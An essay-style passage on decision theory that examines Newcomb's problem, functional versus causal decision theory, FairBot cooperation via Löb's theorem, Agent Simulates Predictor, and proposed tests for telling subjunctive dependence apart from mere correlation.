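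No AI was predicting anything. In another of Naito and Shirado's studies, 201 people played five rounds and learned the forecast after each one. For about half of them, the supposed AI forecast "both boxes" every time. This forecast was correct for 48.5% of them in the first round and 69.3% in the last, because more of them had switched to taking both boxes. The forecast would have been the same whatever they chose, but an observer who saw only its accuracy rise might have concluded that the system was learning how they made decisions.

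## Can a prediction depend on your decision function without anyone running it?

A player who knows how the rock-paper-scissors program works can beat it, because it tallies her moves and has no information about how she chooses them. At the opposite extreme, a predictor could have the agent's whole decision procedure as a computer program and, without ever running it, forecast her choice by proving a theorem about it. People do this in simple cases. For example, a program that doubles whole numbers will never return 7, and anyone can see this without running it.

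### Programs that look for proofs about each other

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that receives the other's source code before choosing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Earlier writers had proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but two versions with slightly different code will defect against each other. Another idea is a program that runs its opponent to see what it does. When two such programs meet, the first has to run the second, which has to run the first, so neither finishes.

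A program called FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express statements about programs, because any program can be encoded as a number. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

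Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. The result isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation. His proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Here □A means "there is a proof of A in PA". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "□A implies A", then PA proves A. So PA can prove "□A implies A" only for statements that it proves anyway. This may be surprising, since "□A implies A" only amounts to the claim that PA's proofs of A are reliable. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A", and logicians know how to construct such sentences.

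1. Suppose L has a proof. Then PA can also prove that L has a proof, and from these two facts it can prove A. So □L implies □A.
2. We are given that □A implies A. So □L implies A.
3. But "□L implies A" is equivalent to L, so we have now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, □L is true, and by step 2 so is A.

Every step can take place inside PA, so PA proves A.

Suppose two FairBots have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

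1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. The first cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B implies A.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
4. Therefore □(A and B) implies (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot will therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the pair as a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by submitting a different program. A program that defected against FairBot would only make FairBot defect as well.

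The argument uses only the fact that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other one does. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they reason from incompatible axioms. For example, a FairBot that adds to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent will still cooperate with one that adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

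Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that check only proofs up to length *k* still cooperate, provided *k* is large enough. The result extends to a wider class of programs whose code need not match. Neither FairBot's output has any causal effect on the other's, yet one can't cooperate while the other defects. Yudkowsky and Soares described the same relation between two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, but here each program searches for proofs about the other.

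Some proofs about what a program returns are simulations written in logical notation, because they write down every step of the program's execution. But the proof that makes two FairBots cooperate can't be like this. Suppose that two identical FairBots check strings of symbols in order of length, and that the first one to count as a proof is 1,000 symbols long. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, each program has to check about 2^1000 shorter strings first. A complete record of the other program's checks couldn't fit into 1,000 symbols. Each FairBot does a great deal of computing to find the proof, but it never runs its opponent.

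### A Newcomb predictor that looks for proofs

A predictor could use FairBot's rule in Newcomb's problem. It would fill the opaque box if it found a proof that the agent will take only that box, and leave it empty otherwise. If the agent's program always takes one box, the predictor easily finds a proof and fills the box. If her program always takes both boxes, no such proof exists and the predictor leaves the box empty. If she takes one box exactly when she can prove that the opaque box is full, she and the predictor are in the same position as two FairBots, so the predictor fills the box and she takes only that one.

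That last agent shows that two parties can predict each other without circularity, but her rule is strange, because someone who had proved that the box was full would normally want the extra $1,000. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post by orthonormal, describes an agent who instead chooses by comparing payoffs. She follows a formal version of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.

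This agent looks for a proof that one of her acts would lead to $1,001,000. If she finds none, she looks for a proof that one would lead to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof. She reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is reliable, and she considers only proofs up to some large length. The predictor reasons in PA, with no limit on proof length.

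ZFC has a short proof that she takes one box if and only if PA proves that she does. The "if" direction holds because ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true. The "only if" direction holds because her search is finite, so its result can be proved step by step in PA. She can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

She first looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, but she won't find one. If she found a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, she would take both. The predictor would then have left the opaque box empty, and she would get only $1,000, so ZFC would have proved something false. Assuming ZFC proves nothing false, she moves on to $1,000,000, finds a proof that taking one box leads to it, and takes one box. PA proves that she does, and the opaque box is full.

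On its own, this model is weak evidence that prediction doesn't require simulation, because the post shows that the predictor's proof exists by noting that PA can follow her computation step by step. The two FairBots are better evidence because their proof leaves out the computation. Together, the models show that an agent can weigh payoffs and take one box because of a proof about her, and that such a proof doesn't have to retrace her reasoning.

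In these models, a prediction can therefore depend on the agent's decision without a simulation of her, but the predictor needs access to her program because it has to start from something that implies what she will do. The program also represents her decision function, so this predictor meets the weaker of Yudkowsky and Soares's two conditions without computing that function. MacAskill's nationality predictor meets neither condition, and it can't prove what an agent will choose from the fact that she is Scottish.

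A predictor might not need the agent's complete program, since the argument about the two FairBots used only one fact about each of them. It could perhaps reason from a general truth about how the agent decides, as a perceptive friend does. But that truth has to be reliable enough to serve as an axiom, and we seldom know anything that reliable about a person. Barasz and colleagues write that people's ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to their models, and they call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. Barnett similarly thinks that predictors and simulations matter mainly to AI systems, because others may be able to read their code and run copies of them.

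### Reading the code for clues

Reading an agent's source code does not guarantee that a prediction depends on her decision function, because a predictor can use the code in the same way that it would use her nationality. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a certain string announcing that the opponent would cooperate. Filan says that this doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, but that such tricks can be better than nothing when there is little time to analyse the other program.

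The string may be a good predictor of cooperation, but anyone can add it to a program that defects. A forecast based on the string depends on how the author wrote the program rather than what it computes. FairBot's response instead depends on what its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues proved that if two opponents provably behave alike towards every program, FairBot treats them alike, however else their code differs.

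They also found that an agent can know what its opponent will do without knowing enough to choose well. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, although FairBot would do better by defecting. In Newcomb's problem, CooperateBot corresponds to a predictor that fills the box for everyone. An agent should take both boxes from such a predictor, but perhaps not from one that fills the box because it has proved that she will take only that box.

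Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to tell these two kinds of opponent apart. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It uses a stronger set of axioms for the second proof, because showing that FairBot defects against such a program requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against CooperateBot. It needs the second check because no program that acts only on what it can prove about its opponents' behaviour can do all this by checking only what the opponent does against it.

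### Agent Simulates Predictor

In the proof-based version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's axioms were stronger than the predictor's, so she could prove that the predictor was reliable. The difficulty called Agent Simulates Predictor arises when she has more computing power than the predictor but can't prove that it is reliable. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski cited this difficulty as a formal counterpart of MacAskill's worry.

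Suppose the predictor is a slow computer with a good understanding of how the agent reasons. She is fast enough to work out everything it will do, so she calculates its forecast before choosing. If it forecast "one box", she knows that the million is there, and she takes both boxes to get $1,001,000. If it forecast "both boxes", she knows that the opaque box is empty, and she takes both to get at least $1,000. The predictor is too slow to run her, but it can see that she will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent who couldn't calculate so well, and simply took one box, would have received $1,000,000.

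Slepnev gave an early formal model of this. In orthonormal's version, the agent and the predictor exchange their methods of reasoning.

| | The agent searches | The predictor searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent trusts the predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All PA proofs | She takes one box, which is full |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | She takes both, and the opaque box is empty |

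In the second case, the predictor's search is finite, so PA can verify how it ends. If it ends with a full box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. She looks for this proof first, so she takes both. If it ends with an empty box, the best she can prove is that taking both leads to $1,000, so again she takes both. ZFC has a short proof that she takes both either way, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results with oracles, idealised devices that answer certain logical questions in one step, so the failure doesn't come from the details of searching for proofs.

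A commenter on orthonormal's post considers whether the agent is right to take both boxes, since her axioms can't show that the predictor's axioms are consistent. From her point of view, the predictor might be unreliable. But the commenter is still worried by how she reaches her decision. She can prove the unhelpful statement that taking one box would get her $0, but not that it would get her $1,000,000. Both statements are technically true, because she doesn't take one box and a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in this logic.

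Agent Simulates Predictor only partly resembles MacAskill's cases. A Scot loses nothing by taking both boxes against a predictor with a fixed rule. In Agent Simulates Predictor, however, the predictor reasons about the agent's program, and the opaque box would be full if her program took one box and the predictor could see that it did. By the standards of FDT's supporters, taking both boxes is therefore a mistake, and it costs her $999,000.

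Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT can avoid this mistake because its agent starts with a graph of what depends on what. If the graph has an arrow from her function to the prediction, she takes one box. The proof-based agent has no graph, so it has to discover the dependence by proving what follows from each act. Agent Simulates Predictor is therefore an objection to one way of supplying the account of counterfactuals that FDT lacks. It supports MacAskill's complaint that the theory is incomplete more than his claim about statistical predictors.

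### Attempts to repair it

The simplest repair is to give the agent stronger axioms, so that she can prove the predictor is reliable, as in the first row of the table. This works for one predictor at a time, but another predictor may have even stronger axioms. It also can't work for two agents trying to predict each other. If each could prove the other's axioms reliable, each could prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

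The agent might instead treat the predictor's axioms as probably consistent and calculate expected payoffs on that basis. This is closer to how people treat an expert whose methods they can't check. But she might then regard her own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent, and so could expect to find the million even if she takes both boxes. One such proposal came without a proof that it avoids this problem.

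In other proposals, the agent stops thinking before she knows too much. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a page that collects posts on the problem, lists Vladimir Nesov's "diagonal method" and Demski's "policy selection" among them. In Demski's approach, the agent does a limited amount of reasoning, chooses a policy for using whatever she works out later, and keeps to it. If she chooses early enough, she doesn't yet know the forecast, and she can see that a policy of taking one box goes with a full box.

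It's hard to say how early an agent must settle her policy. She may need more than a moment's thought to understand the problem, but if she waits too long, she will have calculated the forecast. The right moment depends on the predictor's abilities, so she may have to investigate those before she can know when to stop.

An agent could also keep track of her own running time. Suppose the predictor runs her program for N steps and assumes that she will take both boxes if she hasn't finished by then. She can look for a proof that if she returns "one box" within N steps, she will get $1,000,000. This works if N is much larger than the time she needs to find the proof.

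It fails for some arbitrarily large values of N. Suppose N is a number with *b* binary digits and no pattern that would allow a shorter description. The predictor's program has to contain N, so it is at least about *b* digits long, and any proof about the predictor has to quote the program. But there are 2^b strings of *b* digits, which is more than N, so an agent who checks candidate proofs in order of length will run out of time before she reaches one that is long enough. A cleverer search might find the proof sooner, but this agent would end up with $1,000 even though the predictor was willing to give her the million.

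### Could you be the simulation?

It may make no difference to an FDT agent whether a predictor forecasts her choice by proof or by simulation, because both methods make the forecast depend on her decision function. The method may matter a lot to a CDT agent, because a simulation gives her a way to cause the prediction.

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Scott Aaronson argued that someone facing Newcomb's predictor can't know whether she is the real person or a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what the predictor puts in the box. She can therefore take one box without believing that the future affects the past.

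*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* works out what a CDT agent would do in this position. She assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation, and whichever of the two she is, she wants the real person to have as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, she cannot influence the real person's choice, so she treats the real person as equally likely to one-box or two-box. If she is the real person, she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. On these assumptions, the real person's expected winnings are as follows.

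| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| She takes both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

Taking one box gains $500,000 on average and costs $500, a net gain of $499,500, as in the memory-loss case with a single trial. The even odds about the other choice and the contents of the box don't affect this figure because they add the same amount to both rows.

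She doesn't need to think it very likely that she is the simulation. If the probability is *c*, taking one box is better when

c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000,

which is true whenever *c* is above 1 in 1,001. At less generous stakes she would need more persuading. If the opaque box could hold no more than $2,000, *c* would have to exceed one third.

A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that this covertly assumes backward causation. Its author replied that the predictor first scans the real person, then runs the simulation, and fills the box or leaves it empty depending on what the simulation chooses. The real person chooses only after that. The simulation's choice affects the box in the ordinary way, while the real person's choice doesn't affect it. The unusual feature is that neither of them knows whether she is the real person or the simulation. Another commenter,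 who had made a similar argument in a paper, compared this with knowing that you are descended from someone famous but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. CDT has no special difficulty with that kind of uncertainty.

### What the argument needs

The argument fails if the agent can tell that she is real. Suppose the predictor's simulations always contain a faint hum that real rooms don't. An agent who knows this and hears no hum knows that her choice can't cause the prediction, so under CDT she should take both boxes. The simulated agent hears the hum and knows that taking one box will fill the real agent's box, so she takes one. The real agent then gets $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong. The predictor therefore has its own reason to make the simulation indistinguishable from reality, at least in every respect that the agent might use in choosing.

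The agent also has to care about the real person's winnings. If she is the simulation and cares only about what happens to her, neither choice benefits her, because money in the real world is worth nothing to her and she may cease to exist as soon as she has chosen. If she is real, taking both boxes gets her another $1,000. So a purely self-interested CDT agent takes both boxes however likely she is to be the simulation. In reply to a comment, Aaronson stipulated that her goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and acknowledges that this might be where the argument fails.

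Aaronson thought that any reliable predictor must simulate the agent, because she could base her choice on anything about herself. He imagined someone remembering that a counselor called Andrew had told him off about a candy bar at Camp Kirkville. This person counts 27 letters in "Andrew", "candy bar" and "Camp Kirkville", and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict that choice, the predictor would need to know about the memory and how he would use it. Aaronson concluded that predicting this one decision is as hard as predicting everything else about a person, and that anything capable of it amounts to a copy of that person.

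Some of Aaronson's readers were unconvinced. One replied that the predictor needs to forecast only which boxes someone picks, which might involve only a small part of the brain. This reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether each person had heard of it and agreed with it. Another doubted that people can base a decision on whichever aspect of their experience they choose. Aaronson accepted that the predictor has to capture only the aspects of a person that might affect her choice, but he maintained that it would still create another instance of her while she was choosing.

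This is partly a matter of definition, since Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a program that searched for proofs about an agent would count as her if it predicted her well enough. But the search need not contain anything that corresponds to someone standing in front of two boxes and wondering what to do, so she seems to have little reason to think she might be the program. She has even less reason to think she might be MacAskill's predictor, which looks up where she comes from.

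### Why FDT's argument is different

A CDT agent who takes one box because she may be the simulation treats the simulation and the real person as making separate decisions, one of which affects the box. She holds the other's choice fixed when she considers changing her own. An FDT agent treats the simulation's choice as changing with hers, so she can be certain that she is the real person and still take one box. If the simulation is perfect, she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, so she values taking one box at $999,000 more than taking both, about twice the CDT agent's figure. She would do the same if she were selfish, because the money depends on what her function returns and she is the person who will collect it.

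FDT also doesn't require the predictor to reproduce the whole person. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares (2022) considers a predictor that examines only the algorithm by which he decides. He says that this algorithm, rather than he himself, controls the past in that case. He compares himself to someone checking whether 1331 is prime, who checks whether it is divisible by 7 as one step. If somebody else has already used the answer to that step to place a bet, it would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet.

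The two arguments lead to different choices when the predictor works by proof. Suppose it has the agent's program and has proved what she will do, including how she would respond to any detail of her surroundings, without running anything. Then she can't be a simulation. A CDT agent who would have taken one box against a simulator now takes both, because she has no chance of causing the prediction. An FDT agent still takes one, provided she can recognise that the proof depends on what her decision function returns.

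## What test would separate dependence from mere correlation?

An FDT agent can act on a dependence only if she can recognise it, and a predictor's track record isn't enough to establish it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares require two implementations of a function to agree "even counterfactually", and for logical rather than causal reasons. A predictor who predicts from eye colour can be very accurate without meeting that requirement.

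Supporters and critics of FDT have discussed five tests that might help an agent tell whether a prediction depends on her decision or is merely correlated with it. She could consider what an early commitment would have changed, what a designer of her code could have changed, or whether the predictor uses something she controls. She could also try to match her decision process to the predictor's, or suppose that her function returns "one box" and see what follows.

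### Early commitment

The two contracts that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, one to take a single box and one not to smoke, can serve as a test. Suppose the agent could sign a binding contract to one-box before the predictor started work. If signing would raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.001, she should sign, and by this test the prediction depends on her. Signing the contract not to smoke wouldn't improve her chances of survival, so by the same test the cancer doesn't depend on her. A CDT agent can apply this test because she could actually sign either contract, so she needs no counterpossibles to work out what signing would cause.

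But a prediction can depend on whether the agent signs a contract to one-box without depending on her decision. A predictor might fill the box for everyone listed in a public register of such contracts and leave it empty for everyone else. Signing would then fill the agent's box, but if she never had the chance to sign and decides to take one box, she will find it empty.

The test can also miss a dependence. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect twin in another galaxy. A contract that binds her has no effect on the twin, yet they compute the same function, which is a clear case of subjunctive dependence. The test would also miss the dependence if the predictor scanned her brain yesterday, because a contract she signs today can't affect the scan. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems of this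 kind but keep using it for those already under way.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't define dependence in terms of contracts, but they argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. The causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce reject this step. They hold that a rational agent's choice when the time comes can conflict with what she would have committed to earlier.

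Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, bases a theory on early commitment. An agent now makes one general promise to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an agent's embarrassing secret unless she pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. If she has made the general promise, she refuses, because a commitment to refuse would have kept him from threatening her. Schmied argues that such an agent does everything FDT recommends without having to believe that she can change the past.

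But the promise doesn't determine which commitments would have been good. Schmied concedes in a footnote that the agent still needs the right counterfactuals for that, and treats them as a separate matter. In the invented nationality case, an agent who doesn't know whether she is Scottish can value a commitment to one-box in two ways. If she counts the commitment as evidence of her nationality, it is worth far more than a commitment to take both boxes. If she counts only what it would cause, it is worth $1,000 less than that commitment. She can keep her promise either way. Schmied's theory therefore replaces subjunctive dependence with the value of a policy chosen in advance, but leaves open how to calculate that value.

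One of Schmied's readers objected that the best decision rule to adopt need not recommend the rational act, a conflict familiar from act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied replied that FDT's supporters make a stranger claim, that the act itself is correct. Schmied thought they were right but explained it badly. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses chess to draw a similar distinction. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, it may be good to have committed to one-boxing, but that wouldn't show that the contents of the box depend on the act.

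### The choice of source code

A proposal from 2020 moves the choice back to a designer, who picks the agent's source code before the agent enters the world. A prediction then depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations the designer couldn't break by choosing different code. In a conversation that MIRI published, Soares similarly compared the universe to a Rube Goldberg machine with a slot for the algorithm that the predictors are predicting, and said that some algorithms would do better in the slot than others.

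Suppose brown-eyed people tend to take one box, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A designer can give a brown-eyed agent code that takes both boxes. The predictor will still fill her box, so the designer has broken the correlation. A predictor that simulates the agent will run whatever code he writes, so he can't break the correlation this way and does best to write code that takes one box. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* summarised FDT in these terms: the right act is what the agent that CDT recommends building would do.

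The proposal also covers predictors who infer an agent's code from her behaviour in earlier Newcomb problems, without ever reading or running it. If her code stays fixed, what the designer wrote affects both her record and her present choice. The proposer thought such cases fell outside Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence. A defender of FDT replied that they fit the definition, because the agent's decision procedure produced the record.

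The proposal's author also speculated that a designer could still break some of these correlations by building an agent that changes its actions or code to fool predictors. For example, an agent that takes one box for ten rounds and then takes both would defeat a predictor who merely counted, as long as the agent could tell the rounds apart.

The test is harder to apply to people than to computer programs, partly because it is usually clear where a program's code ends, but nobody has drawn that boundary for a person. Suppose a gene inclines its carriers to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. If the designer can write the agent's decision-making code without changing her genes, he can break the correlation between the gene and her choice. But if the gene helps determine how her brain makes decisions, then choosing her code includes choosing the gene, and the predictor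 is reading part of her code.

Another difficulty is that people don't choose their code. One reader of the proposal pointed out that an agent would need code to choose her code, and more code to choose that code, without end. A second reader replied that she doesn't choose which code she has, only what it does. That stops the regress, but it turns the test back into the original question of what would change if her fixed function returned something else.

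If we take the choice of code literally, the test can reward an agent's code rather than her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who pays only agents who always pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A designer would write such an agent, but another program that made the same choice for a better reason would get nothing. They say that Newcomb's predictor is different because an agent only has to take one box predictably, however she arrives at that choice.

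### Control

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Vaniver proposed testing whether the predictor uses features that the agent can control by deciding to one-box. Nationality fails this test because her decision doesn't affect it.

The words "by deciding to one-box" matter because an agent may be able to change the prediction in some other way. Suppose the predictor judges people's nationality by their accents. An English agent can learn to fake a Scottish accent, get her box filled and then take both boxes. She controls the accent that the predictor relies on, but her decision about the boxes doesn't affect that accent.

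Vaniver meant "control" in a wider sense than causal control. If it meant only causal control, the agent would control no feature of a forecast that was already complete, and she would have to take both boxes even against a simulator. MacAskill had described a physical process that influences both an agent's choice and the contents of the box. Vaniver replied that an FDT agent would one-box only if she thought the process was logically downstream of her decision, and that in the simplest graph the process is upstream.

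An arrow in FDT's graph represents being logically downstream of a decision, so the control test restates subjunctive dependence without explaining it. Vaniver more or less accepted this, and said all the difficulty was in getting from a description of the problem to the graph. The test still helps in drawing the graph, because the agent has to consider what the predictor looked at instead of how often it has been right.

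### A mapping between two functions

A July 2026 variant of FDT is designed to avoid counterpossibles. Its agent looks for a mapping between her decision process and some process in the world, and follows four steps.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This act is her default.
2. She searches for mappings that probably hold between her decision process and parts of the world.
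3. For each mapping, she finds the rule for choosing that would have the best results if adopting it also fixed how the other process behaves. She weights those results by the probability that the mapping holds, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT supposes.
4. If the best rule for a mapping has a higher expected utility than her default, the mapping is exploitable. She adopts the best rule she has found in this way, or falls back on CDT if she has found none.

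Let *f* be her function, which takes situations as inputs and returns choices, and let *g* be the function that the other process computes. A mapping φ pairs the inputs of *f* with inputs of *g*, and the outputs of *f* with outputs of *g*, in a way that we can reverse. The two functions match if

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input *x* that the mapping covers. In words, we get the same answer whether we translate her situation and run *g* on it, or run *f* and translate her choice. If a simulation of her prints 1 for one box and 2 for both, then φ pairs "one box" with 1 and "both boxes" with 2.

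The mapping can hold for only some inputs. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to an insultingly low offer and differently to everything else. The mapping can also hold between processes that work differently inside, such as two programs that use different methods to sort a list but return the same result. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can try it on many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers.

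The test needs more than one input, because a match on a single input doesn't show dependence. If a Scot takes only the opaque box and the nationality predictor has filled it, her choice maps onto its prediction. But if we put $2,000,000 in the transparent box, she will take both boxes. A simulator will predict this, but the nationality predictor, if it keeps to its rule, will still predict that she takes one, so the mapping fails.

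A randomised trial can apply the same idea to a group. Suppose that before the forecast, we toss a coin to assign a choice to each of the thousand Scots and thousand English people, and promise each person $2,000,000 for making the assigned choice. They all do so. The nationality predictor's accuracy falls from 90% to about 50%, while a simulator that includes the promise is right every time.

Nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input. The trial partly gets around this by varying the input, so its results are evidence of dependence but not proof. A predictor who expects everyone to follow a large bribe, and otherwise predicts from nationality, would pass the trial and still ignore the agent's reasoning in the ordinary problem.

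Demski thought that an agent might learn some dependences quite easily. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagined a robot playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an exact simulation of itself. He suggested that, because the copy's move always matches its own, the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. He added that a method that found such dependences by accident might not find the right ones.

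As stated, the variant's last step can go wrong. Suppose the agent knows that the predictor ran a perfect simulation of her, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000. If she starts out thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty, her default of taking both is worth $501,000, and she takes one box. But suppose she knows that she usually takes one box, and so starts out 99.95% sure that the box is full. Her default is then worth $1,000,500, so she takes both boxes, as the predictor will have foreseen. The mistake is to value the default as if she had never found the mapping. If she values both acts with the mapping in place, taking both boxes is worth only $1,000.

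Even with this repair, the variant still relies on counterfactuals, because its third step assumes that if the agent adopted a different rule, the other process would follow that rule too. This assumption is false if the two functions' outputs match only by coincidence, as when two calculators both happen to be pink. Testing the match on more inputs makes a coincidence less likely, so a mapping can be good evidence of subjunctive dependence, but it doesn't explain what that dependence consists of.

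The variant also makes the right choice depend on the agent's ability to find mappings. If two agents face the same predictor but only one sees the match, she is right to take one box and the other is right to take both. An agent can't assume that she would find any mapping that existed, because somebody could build a process that matches hers only if she fails to notice the match.

### Inference from a supposed output

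The agent might instead suppose that her function returns "one box", work out what else is then true or probable, and do the same for "both boxes". She needs no separate account of impossible worlds, since she doesn't yet know which output her function will return. Her conclusions depend on what she may use to reach them.

Critics object that if the agent may use ordinary statistics, FDT turns into a form of EDT in which she doesn't update on what she sees. Suppose a gene is strongly correlated with taking both boxes, and the predictor fills the box only for people who lack it. If the agent learned that her function returns "one box", she would become more confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full. If the gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time in both directions, p1 is 0.999 and p2 is 0.001. She therefore takes one box, which FDT isn't supposed to recommend. The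 same reasoning would stop her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

A supporter of FDT might try to count only inferences about what other functions return, since cancer isn't the output of a function. The critics respond by adding a program to the smoking lesion problem. The program checks whether the agent has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. The program's output is the output of a function, and it is correlated with the output of her decision function. Under this version of FDT, she would therefore refrain from smoking, although the program doesn't respond to her decision. The critics conclude that FDT needs a measure of how two algorithms are related that doesn't reduce to how often their outputs agree, and they doubt that one exists.

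One reply is that the agent should use proofs instead of statistics. Suppose she is a program in a red room, playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The twin is written in a language that differs from hers only in swapping capital and small letters, so translating between the two never changes what a program does. She supposes that her own program cooperates. If nothing in it treats red and blue differently, she can swap the two colours throughout the record of its computation and still have a valid computation. She can therefore conclude that the twin cooperates too, without any figures on how often programs agree. She can't use such an argument to infer from her program's output whether she has a particular gene.

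This reply works well for predictors that the agent understands exactly. If a predictor uses only a rough model of her, there may be nothing to prove, and she needs probabilities for what each program returns. Demski pointed to logical induction, which assigns probabilities to logical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. But he said in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it had so far produced only a kind of evidential conditional, closer in spirit to EDT. If so, the critics' objection applies again when the agent has to deal with uncertain predictions.

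Another reply is that a person's choice may come partly from her genes and partly from what FDT recommends, and that she should vary only the recommendation when she compares her options. Suppose half the people who follow FDT carry the gene, and FDT recommends the same act to all of them. She would then learn nothing about her own genes from the recommendation. The box has a 0.5 chance of being full whichever act she supposes FDT recommends, so she takes both boxes. Like the tickle defence, this reply depends on self-knowledge. If the gene affects which decision function people have, and she doesn't know which one is hers, that function's output could still be evidence about the gene.

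She could also accept the critics' conclusion. Schmied thinks that committing in advance on the basis of EDT "just works". That position is coherent, but its supporters must treat some correlations as relevant that FDT's inventors wanted to ignore. In the gene case above, they would take one box unless they could use something like the tickle defence.

### Applying the tests to five predictors

In the table below, the agent knows how each predictor works, but not whether she is Scottish or carries the gene. The nationality predictor has a fixed rule. "Yes" means the prediction counts as dependent on her decision.

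| Predictor's method | Early commitment | Choice of code | Control | Mapping | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof from source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can find the mapping | Yes, if she can prove the predictor reliable |
| Model fitted to past choices | Yes, if she could have committed before making those choices | Yes, unless code could switch in the last round | Yes, if those choices vary with this one | Yes, if the model matches her on new inputs | With statistics, yes; with proof, only if the inputs were the same |
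| Nationality | No | No | No | No | With statistics, yes; with proof, no |
| Gene | No | No, unless the gene is part of her code | No | No | With statistics, yes; with proof, no |
| What the test relies on | The effects of an earlier promise | The value of code chosen in advance | Subjunctive dependence under another name | A match she can check | Evidence or proof |

The entries for exact simulation and proof assume that she could have committed before the predictor examined her. The entry for nationality under "choice of code" assumes that the designer writes code for one person. If he wrote code for every Scot, and the predictor learned its rule by watching them, his choice could change the rule.

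The tests disagree most about the model fitted to past choices. The early commitment and choice of code tests can both give the wrong answer, because they let the agent change her record. An FDT agent has to know whether her record would have been different if her present decision were different. A promise or a new program introduced years ago would have changed both, but she can't infer from this that her record depends on her decision.

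The mapping test can at least separate two models that have the same record of success. Suppose an agent takes one box whenever the visible sum is less than half the hidden one, and both boxes otherwise. She has always faced a visible $1,000 and a possible hidden $1,000,000. One model has learned only that she takes one box, while the other has learned her rule, and both have been right every time. If we raise the visible sum to $600,000, she takes both boxes, and only the second model predicts this.

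## Is there a sharp line, or any fact, about who is running your algorithm?

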